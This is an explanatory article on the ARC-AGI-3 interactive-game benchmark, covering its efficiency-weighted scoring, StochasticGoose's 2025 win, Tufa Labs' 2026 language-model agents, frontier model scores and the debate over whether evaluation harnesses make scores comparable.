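game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed, and the total is the average over all games.

If a person needs 20 actions for a level and the agent needs 1,400, or 70 times as many, the agent's efficiency is 20 / 1,400, or 1.4%, and its squared score is 0.02%. If this is the first of six levels, it has a weight of 1 in 21 and adds about 0.001% to the score for the game. An agent that takes two or three times the human number of actions would score 25% or 11% on a level, so Smit overstated the penalty when saying on the podcast that this already brings the score close to zero.

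The Foundation would stop such an agent even sooner in its own tests of commercial models. To save money, it stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. On the first level of vc33, that limit would end play before the 25th click, long before StochasticGoose found anything that responded.

Smit agreed on the podcast that the method hadn't worked well on the new games. He said this was because an agent now has to explore very directly, which rules out trying everything that responds.

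### Two numbers that don't compare

When the full benchmark opened, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores aren't comparable with StochasticGoose's 12.58%, because the models played 55 harder games under RHAE, while StochasticGoose played three easier ones under the old formula. For the same reason, the 12.58% doesn't show how StochasticGoose would score on the new private games.

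The published totals aren't detailed enough to convert StochasticGoose's preview score exactly to the current scoring. If it had been equally inefficient on all 18 levels it completed, squaring alone would have cut its 12.58% to about 2%. It probably earned most of its points on a few quick levels, which lose less from squaring. But quick levels tend to come early, and the weights make early levels count for much less. A perfect first level in an eight-level game was worth 12.5% of that game in the preview and is worth 2.8% now.

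### Tufa Labs starts again

For the 2026 contest, Smit and his colleagues turned to language models. A language model is much slower than a small network, but under RHAE it is better to think for a long time and then act once. They first tried a model that predicted the next action directly from the frames, but it didn't generalise well. Smit also thought the design was wrong for the games. In a maze, a person thinks hard about the route at the start and hardly at all along a straight corridor, while a model that chooses one action at a time puts the same effort into every step.

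An agent that writes code can send a series of moves at once. Two existing systems, RGB-Agent and Arcgentica, encouraged the team to try this. Both are *harnesses*, software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and passes on its actions. In Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica AI, one copy of the model directs others that play the game and report back in short summaries.

Tufa Labs' own agent, The Duck, won the first milestone prize of the 2026 contest, for open-source entries submitted by 30 June. ARC Prize called it a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, though the methods have little in common. The Duck runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small language model with openly available weights, which receives the state of the game as Python variables and plays by writing and running code. It can view the board as an image, as a grid of characters or one region at a time. When the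 conversation gets too long, the software drops the oldest messages. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model images.

The entry that came second, Reki, still used StochasticGoose's central idea. Reki is built on Google's Gemma-4-31B, and when clicking one type of object never changes anything, it stops clicking that type for the rest of the level. But this filter only prevents some wasted clicks, and the language model chooses what to try.

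Smit's team said on the podcast that such agents form a theory about the goal and have great trouble giving it up if it is wrong. Some became convinced that they had to empty the energy bar or step on the same region ten times. In ls20, agents often brought the right key to within one move of the exit and stopped. A person would just try the last step, but the agents thought it would take them outside the maze, where they couldn't go.

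The team could also train the model in advance. This had made no sense with three public games, but the team now had 25 and generated many more. Training rewarded the model for completing levels, using few actions and writing code that ran. The contest allowed nine hours on one graphics card for 110 games, or about five minutes per game if the agent played them one after another.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The Foundation announced the results on 4 December. The winning system may have changed a good deal since June. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100%.

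### The large models catch up

Commercial models improved little in the spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September.

On the podcast, released on 1 July, Smit said the field was nowhere close to 100%. A colleague thought a perfect score was essentially impossible because a single wrong guess on one level would spoil it. Under the scoring formula, though, a level finished faster than the human baseline can make up for a slower one in the same game. Smit also said that some of the team believed 100% might be possible in the near future, and GPT-6 nearly reached it two months later.

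The score of a 2026 model depends heavily on its harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
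| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

For the OpenAI and Google models, the higher figure comes from the provider adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's probably does too.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at both settings. More reasoning also made the standard runs cheaper, because the model solved the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan ahead. This let it use fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which StochasticGoose could not have done with any amount of filtering.

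### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally didn't want any harnesses on its official leaderboard. In March, it argued that a person can walk into the testing centre and play without special help, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well. If a harness were full of advice about these games, the score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

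The Foundation had evidence for this view. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, which lets the model search its own history with code, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that success on the games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unseen games.

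Its own example doesn't quite support that, because the researchers hadn't built the harness around tr87 either, so it evidently carried over to at least one new game. The result shows that transfer is unreliable, which is still a good reason to distrust scores on the public set. The Foundation made the same point by releasing a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

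OpenAI raised a different objection in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

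OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and chose the settings that suit its own products. It uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and they contain no advice about puzzle games, unlike a harness that tells the model how to explore. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. Chollet told the outlet that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and costs were clearly reported. By September the Foundation was publishing both kinds of score.

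Harnesses that direct the model's thinking can raise scores further, at least on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%, compared with 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. Part of the gain comes from a second try, because games that scored below 80 were rerun at a higher reasoning setting and the better result was kept.

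### Explaining the 2025 result

StochasticGoose's win could mean that language models really were bad at adapting to new situations, that the test was weak, or that their harnesses and budgets held the models back. The 2026 results support all three explanations to some extent, but each explains a different part of what happened.

The best explanation for StochasticGoose's win is that the test was weak. Its method depended on games that random search could win, a step counter that revealed which actions worked, and a ranking that barely counted wasted moves. After the Foundation changed all three, the top three entries for the first milestone prize all used language models.

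But language models did even worse on the new games, and a game isn't hard for them just because it's too easy for random search. Money wasn't the main obstacle by then. Preview entrants had $1,000 to spend, while the Foundation's tests of leading models in 2026 cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the scores in March were still below 1%.

The harness accounts for more. With the Duke harness, a language model solved all three public preview games in about as many actions as people take, while o3 and Grok 4 had completed nothing on the same games. That model was newer, though, so the harness can't account for the whole improvement. Later results make it easier to separate the two effects. Under the Foundation's standard tests, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning then raised it to 99.9%. The first gain is hard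 to explain unless the earlier model lacked some of the ability.

That ability also differs from skill at ARC's static puzzles. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the second version of those puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but gets 72.44% on the games. Differences between harnesses may explain some of this gap, but the gap still fits the Foundation's original argument that games test things that static puzzles don't.

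It is less clear how the newer models gained the ability. Developers could have trained them on many similar games, as Tufa Labs did openly and as the Foundation suspects developers did with its static puzzles. Making the private games unlike the public ones limits how much this training helps, but a model could still learn general habits of play, such as testing each control once before making a plan.

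Smit's colleagues pointed out that people have such habits too. One of them showed a game to a friend who plays esports professionally, and the friend finished the first level in three seconds without a wasted move. If his years of playing other games count as fair preparation, it is hard to say why training on other games shouldn't count for a model, although a person needs far fewer games.
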